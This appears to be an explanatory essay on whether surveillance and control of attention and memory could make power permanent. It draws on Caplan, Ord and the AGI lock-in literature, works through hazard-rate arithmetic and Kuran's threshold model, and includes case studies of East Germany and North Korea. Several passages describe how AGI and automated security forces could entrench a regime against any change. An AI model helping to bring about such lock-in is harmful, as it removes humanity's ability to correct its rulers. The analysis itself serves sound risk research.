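# Irreversible entrenchment of power through technologies that mediate human attention and memory

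## What it would mean for power to become irreversible

Irreversible entrenchment of power is a hypothetical condition in which nobody has a realistic chance of replacing the people who rule, or the rules that give them their position. Ordinary entrenchment comes in degrees and includes anything that lowers the chance of replacement, such as a president packing a court or closing a newspaper. The stronger claim is that technologies that watch people, direct their attention, or hold what they remember could make replacement so unlikely that an arrangement of power would outlast every force that has ended such arrangements before.

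The best-known version of the idea is George Orwell's novel *1984*, published in 1949. Since about 2005, a few economists, philosophers and AI researchers have tried to turn it into an argument that evidence could support or weaken. The economist Bryan Caplan wrote its history, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave a reason to rank it beside human extinction. Allan Dafoe, who studies AI governance, lists "robust totalitarianism" among four sources of catastrophic risk from AI. He names lie detection, social manipulation and ubiquitous sensors among the means of achieving it, in a passage quoted in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

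### Lock-in and unrecoverable dystopia

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) gives the most careful definition. A feature of the world's long-term future locks in at a certain time if it is notably uncertain before that time and only a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-trivial probability afterwards. These are the probabilities that an imagined observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating the weather or the exact genes of future people as random. We can also be uncertain about what those probabilities are. Someone who gives a government an even chance of being "very stable" means that she does not know whether it is the kind of government that is very likely to persist or the kind that is not.

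Ord had earlier described lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because it depends on who has the ability to change what, which is unclear for beings designed to dislike a change. This matters for technologies of attention and memory, which act on what people want and think of as much as on what they can do. A population that could overthrow its rulers but never thinks of doing so still has the ability to change its future, yet it may be locked in by the test of shrinking uncertainty. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that this test does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument.

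Lock-in and entrenchment are different. Human extinction is a lock-in that entrenches nobody. A dynasty that holds power for three centuries is entrenched, but it hasn't narrowed the long-run future much if an open struggle over what comes next follows. Writers disagree about how long a lock-in must last. *AGI and Lock-in* reserves "global value lock-in" for conditions that hold for at least millions of years. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay by the founder of Formation Research, a group that studies the subject, requires only centuries.

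*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) classes some forms of irreversible entrenchment with extinction as existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the most obvious way to lose that potential, but an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation would also destroy it, as would an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. According to the EA Forum entry on the subject, Ord calls such a dystopia undesired if nobody living there wants it, enforced if only some do, and desired if most do. Orwell's world is the standard example of the enforced type. A regime that erased all knowledge of other ways to live would move toward the desired type, because its subjects would not know of any alternative.

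In passages that 80,000 Hours reproduces, Ord writes that a dystopia can be an existential catastrophe without being impossible to break out of or lasting millions of years. He classifies it by humanity's position when the regime ends. It was an existential catastrophe if extinction or collapse has by then become much more likely than recovery, and what he calls a dark age if all the chances of success are still open. Four hundred years of tyranny could therefore be either. The regime doesn't have to be cruel. In a passage that *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes, Ord says that merely locking in the present state of civilisation would count as an existential catastrophe if our potential greatly exceeds it.

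### Why totalitarian states ended

A totalitarian state is a dictatorship that tries to control beliefs and private life as well as political conduct. In *What the Future* (2005), a blog post on Econlib, Caplan asked whether the main totalitarian states were short-lived for inherent or accidental reasons. If the reasons were inherent, the world has little to fear from a lasting totalitarian state, but if they were accidental, later rulers could learn from the mistakes. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Caplan concluded that the reasons were mostly accidental.

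He finds that these regimes ended through defeat in war or through succession. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years, and only foreign armies removed its government. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and his own generals favoured a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao, by contrast, ruled until they died, and their successors relaxed control. Nikita Khrushchev kept the structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let some anti-Stalinist writers publish. The colleagues who later removed him stopped public discussion of the party's mistakes but did not bring back mass murder. By 1985 reliable veterans of the Stalin years were hard to find, and the party chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost control of his moderate reforms. The Eastern European satellites fell in 1989 and the Soviet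 Union in 1991. China changed faster after Mao died in 1976. Deng Xiaoping took over after a brief struggle, reduced the role of ideology in daily life and effectively returned farming to private hands.

Caplan argues that these systems fell because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He rejects the popular view that they fell because they did not work, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. In a later online discussion of Orwell's novel, Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary*, he suggested that the first generation differs from the rest because revolutions select for bloodthirsty true believers, so the prospects are bleak until that generation has died off.

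The evidence is thin, as Caplan himself says. The communist states of Eastern Europe collapsed together, so they count as roughly one observation. With so few cases, nobody can rule out that economic trouble made a reformer likely, whereas Caplan thinks a hard-line party carelessly let one in.

Caplan argues that successors relaxed mainly because they could compare their country with the outside world. People in freer countries were visibly richer and happier, and news of this leaked in. Senior officials were the most likely to see it first-hand, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can cut contact with foreigners, which he calls the hermit strategy, and it will probably last a few generations longer if it does. But a closed country stops borrowing ideas, falls behind its neighbours, and may become so weak that they can remove its government at little risk. This dilemma disappears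 if no freer countries are left. Under a single totalitarian world state, nobody could point to a better life elsewhere and no rival could overtake a stagnant economy. Orwell's three warring empires, all equally poor, would avoid the dilemma almost as well.

Because of this history, Caplan thinks that better surveillance would help a regime root out dissent but is "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". After Stalin, the Soviet state kept a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Ordinary opposition was already under control, and the danger came from sceptics inside the party who hid their doubts. He therefore fears technologies that would identify such sceptics, stop people from becoming sceptics, or remove the need for a successor: brain scans to screen party members, drugs that make people docile but leave them productive, genetic testing and engineering for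 obedience, and life extension for the leader. Jack Rafferty has since made a similar argument about brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or stimulate it.

80,000 Hours and Ord both give surveillance more weight. Ord says AI could monitor in detail everything that happens in public places, physical and online, though he adds that the internet and encrypted messages also help rebels. Part of the disagreement is about who is being watched. Street cameras do nothing about a politburo member who keeps his doubts to himself. Technologies that shape attention and memory could influence him much earlier, because an official who has never seen a convincing picture of another way of life has less basis for scepticism. That possibility fits Caplan's account better than surveillance does, although his chapter does not develop it.

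Life extension is the weakest item on Caplan's list. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman report a then unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for reasons other than aging. Stalin and Mao were far more secure than the average dictator, so the finding does not refute what Caplan says about them, but it does show how unusual they were.

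Caplan ends by estimating a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. With cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, it would be 3% if parents remained free to choose and 10% if governments regulated heavily. The estimate therefore varies by a factor of 250 with the number of countries, and by a little over three with who controls the screening. Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, had suggested in a 2006 paper that a breakthrough in a technology such as AI or nanotechnology might let one country or bloc subdue the others. Caplan finds this highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough before its owner could do so. He calls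 his estimates guesswork, and wrote on Econlib in the same year that he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect that campaigns against other global dangers would end in totalitarianism.

### The arithmetic of permanence

80,000 Hours describes Caplan's 5% as the risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism and thinks the true figure is much lower because most long-lasting regimes would not be truly perpetual. But Caplan's estimate is for a government that lasts a thousand years, so this objection does not apply to it.

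The difference can be stated exactly using the hazard rate, which is the chance that an arrangement of power ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. If the rate stays constant at *h*, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*, and half of all such arrangements end within ln 2 / −ln(1 − *h*) years, or roughly 0.69/*h* when *h* is small.

| Yearly hazard | Half have ended after | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
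|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | about 2 in a billion |
| 0.2% | about 350 years | 82% | 14% |
| 0.02% | about 3,500 years | 98% | 82% |

If the hazard fell a hundredfold, a government that would probably have ended within a human lifetime would probably outlast every state on record. It would still end eventually, because for any constant annual hazard *h* above zero, the chance of surviving *t* years, (1 − *h*)^*t*, approaches zero as *t* grows.

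Permanence requires a hazard that keeps falling, and falls fast enough. Let the yearly hazards be *h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃ and so on, each below 1. The chance of never ending is the infinite product (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃)…, which is above zero exactly when the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + … is finite. Because 1 − *h* is never larger than e^(−*h*), the product cannot exceed e raised to minus the sum, which is zero if the sum is infinite. Conversely, if the sum is finite, the hazards approach zero. Once they are below one half, each factor 1 − *h* is at least e^(−2*h*), so the product of the remaining factors has a positive lower bound.

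Two regimes that both start with a hazard of 2% illustrate this. In the first, the hazard falls by a twentieth every year. The hazards add up to 0.4, so the regime has about a 67% chance of never ending. In the second, the hazard in year *t* is 2% divided by *t*. That sum grows without limit, so the regime is certain to end, but it would take about 600 trillion years for half of such regimes to do so. Knowing that a government is certain to end may therefore be no comfort to the people living under it. It is more useful for them to know how low its hazard is and whether it is still falling.

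Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how a regime's yearly chance of ending might keep falling. A dominant government would not need total stability at the start. It could invest enough to be safe for a few decades, use that time to extend its expected life to a few hundred years, and continue from there. The three also argue that a society with a fixed yearly chance of entering a highly stable state should be expected to enter one eventually, just as a regime with a constant yearly chance of ending eventually ends. This assumes that the chance stays fixed, and nobody has measured it. They do point out that if such states became permanently very unlikely, that would itself suggest that something had already stabilised.

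The average hazard among surviving regimes can also fall even when no individual regime's hazard does. Suppose half of all regimes have a constant annual hazard of 2% and the other half have one of 0.02%. After two hundred years, about 98% of the survivors would come from the sturdier half, so the average hazard among survivors would have dropped steeply although no regime had entrenched itself. Long survival is evidence that a regime was sturdy, but showing that a technology made it sturdy requires more evidence, such as a comparison with similar regimes that lacked the technology.

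### Dependence, exit and the loss of alternatives

A regime can end in several ways, and the risks from separate causes roughly add up. If four causes each contribute half a percentage point to a yearly risk of 2%, a ruler who eliminates three of them still faces a risk of 0.5% a year. Half of such regimes would then end within about 138 years instead of 34. So it matters which causes a technology would remove. *AGI and Lock-in* sorts the past causes into four groups: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technical or social change that favours new values, and rebellion from within. The groups overlap, and the list may be incomplete.

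Three mechanisms connect technologies of attention and memory to those causes. One is dependence, a state in which people can no longer do without a system because they have lost the skills, resources or institutions that would replace it. Dependence would chiefly weaken rebellion from below. A general strike or a mass refusal to obey works only if people can survive until a new order replaces the old one, which is hard for those who can get food, money or information through only one channel. Caplan lists making citizens dependent on the state for their livelihood among the reasons totalitarian governments took over the economy. But those governments also depended on soldiers, police and clerks, and many governments have fallen when such people turned against them or stood aside. The population's dependence does not prevent this. Replacing the soldiers and clerks with loyal machines might,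 and the case for extremely stable AI institutions starts from that possibility.

Exit is the ability to leave a state, a platform or a device without severe hardship. Caplan argues that when people can leave, separate governments compete to keep their population and capital, which pressures them to treat citizens well. Emigrants also send home news and money, and some organise an opposition abroad. Without exit, this pressure would disappear, and so would the base from which outsiders can help. The effect on rebellion is less clear. People who cannot leave may be easier to control, but the most discontented, who would otherwise have left, would remain in the country.

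The loss of alternatives means that people no longer know or remember that things were, or could be, different. It could make a successor less likely to lose faith, which Caplan thought was the decisive cause. It would also weaken popular revolt, since people rarely organise for an arrangement they cannot imagine, and slow the spread of new values. Of the three mechanisms, only this one would affect the rulers as well as the ruled. But an elite that controls what everyone else remembers has to keep an accurate record for itself, or it will start basing decisions on its own fictions, and anyone who can read that record will know of the alternatives.

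All three could hold completely inside one country and still leave it open to invasion by stronger neighbours, which is why Caplan's estimate depends so heavily on the number of independent states.

Control of attention and control of memory work on different timescales. Controlling attention means deciding what people look at now, by ranking one report above another, flooding a channel with distraction or making a page slow to load. The buried information still exists in archives and in the memories of people who saw it, and the effect lasts only while somebody keeps up the effort. Controlling memory means changing what people can find later, by destroying records, rewriting them or letting the last witnesses die without passing on what they knew. This takes longer, often a generation, but it can show hysteresis, meaning that the effect remains after its cause has gone. For example, a burnt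 archive is still lost after the censor who ordered the burning resigns. Control of attention can also turn into control of memory, because if people ignore something for forty years, there may be nobody left who remembers it. Control of attention lowers the hazard only while the ruler maintains it, whereas a successful erasure keeps the hazard lower even in years when the ruler does nothing.

### The objection from history

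Nobody has ever built a permanent regime. Empires, churches and ruling parties that called themselves eternal have ended or changed beyond recognition, and the modern states that pursued total control most ruthlessly were among the shorter-lived. Caplan notes that ordinary authoritarian governments, which demand less of their subjects, have lasted considerably longer. Given this record, a sensible default is to assume that any new arrangement of power will also be temporary, whatever technology it uses.

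The historical record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a few thousand years of history could not reveal a permanent regime even if one existed. We can only observe that a government has not ended yet. The record does show that governments have tended to face a high risk of ending in any given period.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that hazards were high for four reasons, which technology may remove. A world government would face no foreign intervention. Medicine might end ageing, and AI systems would not age. Technical change would stop disrupting values once all the major technologies existed, or earlier if one coalition was already too strong for any newcomer. Automated security forces would not join a coup. Most of this presupposes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim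 only that such stability would be feasible and do not address whether anyone would choose it.

This is a good answer to the bare historical induction, because a pattern gives little guidance once its causes have gone. But it replaces the induction with a forecast about technology, and such forecasts have been wrong before. Orwell expected electronics to strengthen the police, but critics whom Caplan cites observe that fax machines and photocopiers helped people behind the Iron Curtain to learn about the outside world and to organise. The reply also covers only the causes that somebody has thought to list. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges this gap. It identifies no credible objection to total stability, but it also has no argument that identifies and excludes every source of value drift, the gradual change in the goals that a person, institution or AI system pursues. A single source that continued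 at a constant rate, however low, would be enough to end the regime.

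## East Germany: heavy surveillance and a sudden collapse

East Germany is a natural first test of the argument because few governments have watched their people more closely, and its collapse surprised almost everyone. Historians usually estimate that in 1989 the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, the secret police of the ruling Socialist Unity Party, had about 91,000 full-time staff and between 170,000 and 190,000 unofficial informants. In a country of about 16.5 million people, that was roughly one full-time employee for every 180 inhabitants, or about one person in sixty including informants. The full-time staff had about doubled since the early 1970s, and the ministry was at its largest in the year the state collapsed.

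Stasi officers opened letters, tapped telephones and recruited informants in workplaces, churches and opposition groups. From the 1970s they often preferred quieter methods to arrest, such as spreading rumours about dissidents, blocking their careers or turning their friends against them. The Berlin Wall had closed the last easy way out of the country in 1961, and East Germans depended on the state for most jobs and housing. They still knew about alternatives, however, because most of them watched West German television.

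### The autumn of 1989

In May 1989 Hungary began to dismantle the fence along its border with Austria. That month the East German government announced that almost 99% of voters had backed its candidates in local elections, and activists who had observed the counting found that officials had falsified the result. Thousands of East Germans travelled to Hungary that summer hoping to cross into Austria. On 11 September Hungary let them through, and more than 10,000 left within days. Others took refuge in the West German embassy in Prague until the East German government agreed on 30 September to let them go west by train. On 3 October it stopped visa-free travel to Czechoslovakia.

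Meanwhile, people in Leipzig had begun gathering on Mondays after prayers at St Nicholas Church. About a thousand came on 4 September. On 7 October Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev attended celebrations of the state's fortieth anniversary while police beat demonstrators in several cities. Two days later about 70,000 people marched around Leipzig's ring road past police and soldiers, who did not shoot. The party replaced its leader, Erich Honecker, with Egon Krenz on 18 October, but the crowds kept growing, and on 4 November hundreds of thousands filled the centre of East Berlin. On 9 November a party spokesman announced by mistake that new travel rules applied immediately. So many people went to the crossing points that the guards opened them.

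The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November 1989, 66 days after the first Monday march of September. Protesters occupied the Stasi's office in Erfurt on 4 December and its Berlin headquarters on 15 January 1990. East Germans held a free election that March, and their country joined West Germany in October.

### Kuran's model of hidden opposition

The economist Timur Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, tried to explain why a government that looked so secure could lose control so fast, and why hardly anyone had expected it. His answer was preference falsification, which means pretending in public, out of fear, to support what one privately opposes. He argued that Eastern Europeans hid their dislike of their governments so well that they misled one another about the chances of a successful revolt. He had published the core of the theory before the Wall fell, so he did not invent it to fit the events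 in Leipzig. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) argued that a government that appears unshakeable could lose its support after a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size.

In the model, a person who dislikes the government can either pretend to support it and live with the discomfort of lying, or oppose it openly and risk penalties such as losing her job or going to prison. These penalties shrink as more people protest, because the police cannot punish everybody and friends stop shunning those who speak out. She joins when public opposition reaches her threshold, the level at which the penalties are no worse for her than the discomfort of pretending.

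In an invented example, the expected punishment for protesting is 100 − *S*, where *S* is the percentage of people already protesting. A woman joins once her discomfort at hiding her opinion is at least as great as the expected punishment. If her discomfort is 80, she joins when *S* reaches 20, so her threshold is 20%. If she becomes angrier and her discomfort rises to 90, her threshold falls to 10%. It also falls to 10% if her feelings stay the same but the government becomes milder, reducing the expected punishment to 90 − *S*. Thresholds therefore depend on both private opinion and expected punishment.

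The idea of a threshold came from the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), who defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group he would have to see join first. "Instigators" have a threshold of 0%, and people who would never join have a threshold of 100%.

Kuran's example has ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first protests alone, which makes public opposition 10%. Nobody else has a threshold that low, so nobody joins. Suppose the second person has a bad day at a government office and her threshold drops from 20 to 10. She joins the first protester, and opposition reaches 20%. That brings in the third person, which raises it to 30% and brings in the fourth, and so on until the ninth person joins at 80%. The tenth stays at home. Nine people are now protesting instead of one, because one person's feelings changed slightly.

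The example depends on the convention that a threshold counts only the people who are already protesting. If the second person also counted herself, her joining would bring the total to 20%, and the revolt would start without any change in her threshold. *COU 4*, a university teaching page on mass uprisings, lists the proportions with and without the person deciding for a group of a hundred, where they differ by only one percentage point. In a group of ten, the difference is large enough to reverse the result.

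Small changes elsewhere in the list matter as much, as these variations on the ten people show.

| Thresholds (%) | Average | Final number protesting |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 9 |
| 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 2 |
| 0, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 60, 100 | 30 | 1 |

The people in the last row are much readier to protest on average than those in the second, yet their revolt never starts. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) gives a simpler example, with thresholds counted in people. Ten agents with thresholds from 0 to 9 all end up taking part. If five have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9, the average is still 4.5, but only five take part. In real populations, such differences can arise by chance. *Threshold Models Revised* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020)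 describes how Granovetter drew groups of a hundred at random from the same population. Their average thresholds were almost identical, but the cascades stalled at widely varying points.

A lack of visible protest is therefore poor evidence that a state is stable. The first and last groups in the table each have one protester, so an observer in the street could not tell how close either was to revolt. In the previous section's terms, a state's yearly hazard can rise sharply without any visible change.

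Kuran's model is hard to test because, by its own account, nobody can observe thresholds in advance. Almost any outcome can therefore be explained afterwards by choosing suitable ones. Asking people later helps little, because those who join late tend to claim that they had always opposed the old order (Gimelstein 2013, summarizing Kuran's article). Kuran's prediction that revolutions will continue to surprise us is also hard to disprove, since a revolution that everyone expected would probably have been prevented or conceded early. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (Lustick and Miodownik 2020) tests the model on simulated populations and looks for conditions that make cascades more or less likely. Such simulations can show that the mechanism works as described, but not that it operated in Leipzig.

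A blog essay, *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012), argues that important things got lost between Granovetter's model of riots and the later talk of "Twitter revolutions". Threshold models are easy to simulate, which helps to explain their popularity. But they track only how many people have joined, and leave out what else people in Leipzig knew, such as who was marching, whether the marchers were peaceful and what the police had done the week before.

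### What the Stasi could and could not control

Despite those reservations, the model helps distinguish the ways a government could use technology against a revolt. As an example, we can use the second row of the table, where nine people end up protesting, and assume the ruler can intervene once.

He could hide protesters. If everyone sees only half of them, the second person sees 5% when she needs 10%, so she stays at home. He could also punish protest more harshly. If that adds ten points to every threshold except the first person's, the revolt again stops at one person. Or he could detain the second person before she protests. One protester among the nine people still at large is about 11%, short of the 20% that the third person needs. Even if the third person joined anyway, opposition would rise only to 22%, and the next person needs 30%.

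East Germany hid much of the evidence of public discontent. Its newspapers and broadcasters ignored the first protests and then blamed them on a few "antisocial thugs", as The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) recounts. The state also suppressed its own opinion research. From 1966 to 1990 the Central Institute for Youth Research ran several hundred surveys of students, apprentices and young workers, but for most of that time its researchers could not publish any of their work. Kern and Hainmueller later obtained one of these surveys, conducted between November 1988 and February 1989, and report in *Opium for the Masses* (2009) that about a third of respondents disagreed, fully or largely, that political power was exercised in ways consistent with their views. Publishing that figure would have shown them that many others felt the same way.

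But the government could not hide the Monday marches from the people who were there. The marches took place in the centre of a large city at a known time, so anyone curious could go and look. By 9 October, people could see from the marches that others were willing to join them.

The Stasi also deterred dissent effectively for as long as people believed they would be punished. Those who applied to emigrate could lose their jobs or face prosecution. The threat lost much of its force in October 1989, because 70,000 people had marched and gone home unharmed. The Stasi could supply names, but someone still had to order the arrests and someone had to carry them out.

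The Stasi's record on learning private opinions early is mixed. It knew the committed dissidents, whose thresholds were near zero, well. In June 1989 it counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, and a few prominent members of the new opposition parties later turned out to have been its informants. But it needed to know how many ordinary citizens had thresholds of 10% or 20%, and most of them had done nothing suspicious. An informant could report a colleague's jokes about Honecker but not what she would do if she saw 70,000 people in the street, which she might not have known herself.

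Opinion surveys could not fill the gap either. In the survey from the last winter before the collapse, 64% of respondents agreed, fully or largely, that they were convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview, and 78% said they felt closely attached to East Germany. Some may have lied, even though the forms were unmarked and the researchers collected them in a sealed urn. Or the answers may have been honest but a poor guide to what people would do ten months later. In either case, an average would not have warned the party, for the same reason that the averages in the table do not show which group is about to revolt.

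Punishing people for their opinions also makes it harder for a government to learn what they think. The more people have to lose by speaking openly, the more carefully they hide their opinions from neighbours and the police. A government that relies on fear therefore loses some of the information it needs to judge how much fear is enough. The Stasi had little to go on except what people said and wrote. Software that infers opinions from behaviour might weaken this trade-off, and relevant evidence from China's automated surveillance appears later.

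### West German television

Caplan thought that communist elites had lost faith in the system because they compared their countries with richer, freer ones. Many political scientists believed more broadly that Western broadcasts had turned whole populations against communism. East Germany was their favourite example, since its people shared a language with the broadcasters and, by the 1980s, 85% to 90% of them regularly watched West German television.

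Kern and Hainmueller tested this using the Dresden district in the south-east, most of which was cut off from the West German television signal by hills and distance. In their sample of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, 64% of those in Dresden never watched West German television, against 2% in seven other districts. Simply comparing viewers with non-viewers could mislead, because people who already disliked the government may have been keener to watch. But if Dresden was otherwise similar to the other districts, access to the broadcasts was assigned roughly at random.

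The calculation, in its simplest form, divides one gap by another:

effect of watching = (average support elsewhere − average support in Dresden) ÷ (share watching elsewhere − share watching in Dresden)

Respondents rated their agreement with three statements, about Marxism-Leninism, attachment to the country and the exercise of power, on a scale from one to four. The share who watched West German television was about 67 percentage points higher elsewhere than in Dresden. A gap of 0.1 points in average support would therefore imply an effect of about 0.15 points for the people whose viewing depended on where they lived.

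The broadcasts increased support for the government. The simplest estimates of the increase ranged from 0.15 to 0.22 points on a one-to-four scale, and most were between 0.19 and 0.26 after adjustment for age, sex, parents' occupations and other characteristics. Kern and Hainmueller put the increase at 11% to 15%, but it is closer to 7% to 9% of the average answer on that scale. A naive comparison of viewers with non-viewers showed almost no difference, as one would expect if discontented people had sought out the broadcasts.

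The most likely reason is that people watched for fun. About 1,150 respondents had also rated their satisfaction with their leisure options on a five-point scale, and access to West German television raised it by about 0.4 points. Watching also lowered attachment to West Germany by about 0.17 points, which would fit the rival explanation that news of unemployment and crime put viewers off capitalism, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

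Applications to emigrate were also more common where people could not receive West German television. In 1988 people in the Dresden district filed 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, compared with an average of 7.45 across the eight districts. Within the district, counties without reception averaged 6.03 applications per 1,000 from 1985 to 1988, and those with at least partial reception averaged 2.82. Television was clearly not the only influence, since the rate in districts that had reception ranged from 2.4 in Schwerin to 11.8 in East Berlin.

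Party officials noticed the effect too. In the 1960s youth squads had torn down aerials that pointed west, but by the 1980s citizens were demanding better reception. When the postal authorities wanted to remove an illegal satellite dish in the town of Weissenberg, the mayor and local party officials objected that residents had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country. These officials had a motive to exaggerate, since they would have had to face the angry viewers. Still, the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, believed enough of such reports to legalise almost all private dishes in August 1988.

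The study has limits, some of which Kern and Hainmueller discuss. The institute could survey only young people, so the survey doesn't show how older viewers reacted. The main comparison is between one district and seven others, and any unmeasured peculiarity of Dresden would distort it. Dresden did resemble the other districts in housing, consumer spending and 1946 election results, and East Germans moved house so rarely that few can have left Dresden for better television reception. A 1984 survey gave similar results, as did a comparison with 167 people in Greifswald, a north-eastern town that also had poor reception, which makes it less likely that the findings were due to something particular to Dresden.

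Greater contentment in a quiet year may not have meant less protest in a crisis. West German news showed the demonstrations of 1989 to viewers whose own media hid them, which could have made even fairly satisfied people more willing to protest. *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes* (Kern, 2011) again used the gap in reception, with regional data on protest as well as surveys, and concluded that foreign broadcasts had not helped the protests to spread. *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, by Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, summarises a spatial analysis they published in 2015, which also found no evidence that television had played an important part in mobilising people.

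These results count against a large regional effect, but other effects remain possible. If news footage encouraged people in Leipzig to protest, and travellers and telephone calls then carried the news to Dresden, protest would have grown in both regions and a comparison between them would show little difference. Two effects of television might also have cancelled out, if it made viewers more content than people around Dresden but better informed about the protests. Crabtree and colleagues say there is too little evidence to establish whether mass media affect protest under authoritarian rule.

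The studies weaken the simple idea that people who can see a better life elsewhere will turn against their rulers. Most East Germans could see one on Western television every evening for decades, and in the 1980s those with reception were, if anything, slightly more loyal than those without it. People around Dresden, where reception was poor, still knew about the West from radio, letters and visiting relatives, so the studies measure what television added to a comparison that everyone could already make. They don't show what would happen in a country whose people know nothing of life abroad.

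They also don't test Caplan's claim, which concerned senior officials. A Politburo member who concludes that the West is richer can change policy, whereas a shop assistant can do little except apply to leave. If both effects are real, a ruler might do best to let the public enjoy foreign entertainment while worrying about how the news affects his colleagues. That would control attention without erasing anything, and East Germany's rulers arrived at it by accident.

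### Moscow and the Hungarian border

The East German government had faced a mass uprising once before, in June 1953, when strikes and demonstrations spread to hundreds of towns and Soviet tanks crushed them. Soviet forces also crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and led the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. In 1989 the Soviet Union still had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany, but Gorbachev had made it increasingly clear that he would not use them to save allied governments, and they stayed in their barracks.

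In Kuran's model, this shock differs from one person's bad day because it lowers the expected risk of protesting for everybody at once. If every threshold above zero in the first row of the table fell by ten points, two people would join the first protester immediately and the rest would follow in larger steps. The Stasi could report what Gorbachev was saying but could not stop such a change, because its informants in Leipzig had no influence over decisions in Moscow.

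The Wall worked because East Germany's allies also guarded their western borders, and the whole barrier failed when Hungary stopped. About 340,000 people, or roughly one in fifty East Germans, moved to West Germany in 1989. Their departure could have either weakened or strengthened protest. It removed many of the most discontented, who might otherwise have marched, and emigration had long relieved pressure on the government. But leaving in the autumn of 1989 was also a public act. Each trainload showed those who remained how many of their neighbours had been pretending to support the government, and some of the Leipzig marchers answered those who wanted to go with the chant "We are staying here".

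The wider pattern suggests that Soviet support mattered more than the quality of domestic surveillance. The secret police of Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania differed greatly in size and method, but the communist governments of all five countries lost power within months of one another after losing Soviet protection. The ruling parties of China, Cuba and North Korea, which had not depended on Soviet troops to stay in power, survived. This evidence is not decisive, because revolt in one country encouraged revolt in the next, so the six collapses, including East Germany's, were not independent.

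Soviet restraint does not explain everything either. East Germany had its own army, police and armed factory militias, and on 9 October it had assembled thousands of armed men in Leipzig who could have fired without Soviet help. Local commanders hesitated, the leadership in Berlin gave no clear order, and the crowd was far larger than expected. Nobody knows whether more ruthless leaders could have held on for some years without Soviet support.

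The behaviour of the crowds is even harder to explain. An eyewitness who was in the crowds in Warsaw, Budapest, Berlin and Prague wrote in The New York Review of Books that the archives have revealed a good deal about leaders and diplomats but little about why ordinary people came out. In *What happened in Eastern Europe*, Chirot doubts that an economic, political or cultural explanation alone can account for events in which everything was connected.

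East Germany is therefore better evidence about the limits of surveillance in a dependent state than about surveillance in general. The Stasi probably reduced the risk of rebellion for decades by keeping dissidents isolated and everyone else cautious. But it could not reduce the risk that a foreign protector would withdraw its support. A world government, or any state strong enough to need no protector, would not face that risk.

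## North Korea: a population cut off from outside information

North Korea's rulers have tried to stop everyone in the country from watching foreign television, which most East Germans watched every evening before their government fell. The North Korean state was founded in 1948, and power has passed from Kim Il Sung to his son and then his grandson. At 78 years old, the state has outlasted the Soviet Union. It is the closest current example of what Caplan called the hermit strategy.

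Outsiders know about this isolation mainly from people who left and from devices smuggled out of the country. The UN has had no international staff there since 2020. The fullest recent account, *Situation of human rights in the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (OHCHR, 2025), is based on the UN human rights office's interviews with 314 victims and witnesses who had left. The North Korean government rejects such findings. *North Korea slams UN report on human rights abuses as ‘propaganda’* (Kim, 2026) describes its response to the latest UN report.

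### Radios, phones and signed files

The oldest part of the system is the fixed-channel receiver. Anyone who brings in a foreign radio or television must submit it for inspection, and technicians alter its hardware so that it picks up little or no foreign broadcasting. Almost nobody can use the internet. Phones and computers connect instead to a domestic network that carries only approved sites and services.

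Smartphones could have undone much of this, because people can copy a film from one to another in seconds. By 2022 perhaps 50% to 80% of the population had a mobile phone of some kind. *Project Reveal*, Williams and Schiess's study of North Korean devices, found that the state had restricted such copying through the phones' own software. From about 2012 the authorities pushed users to install software that checks every incoming file for a digital signature and deletes the file if the signature is missing or wrong.

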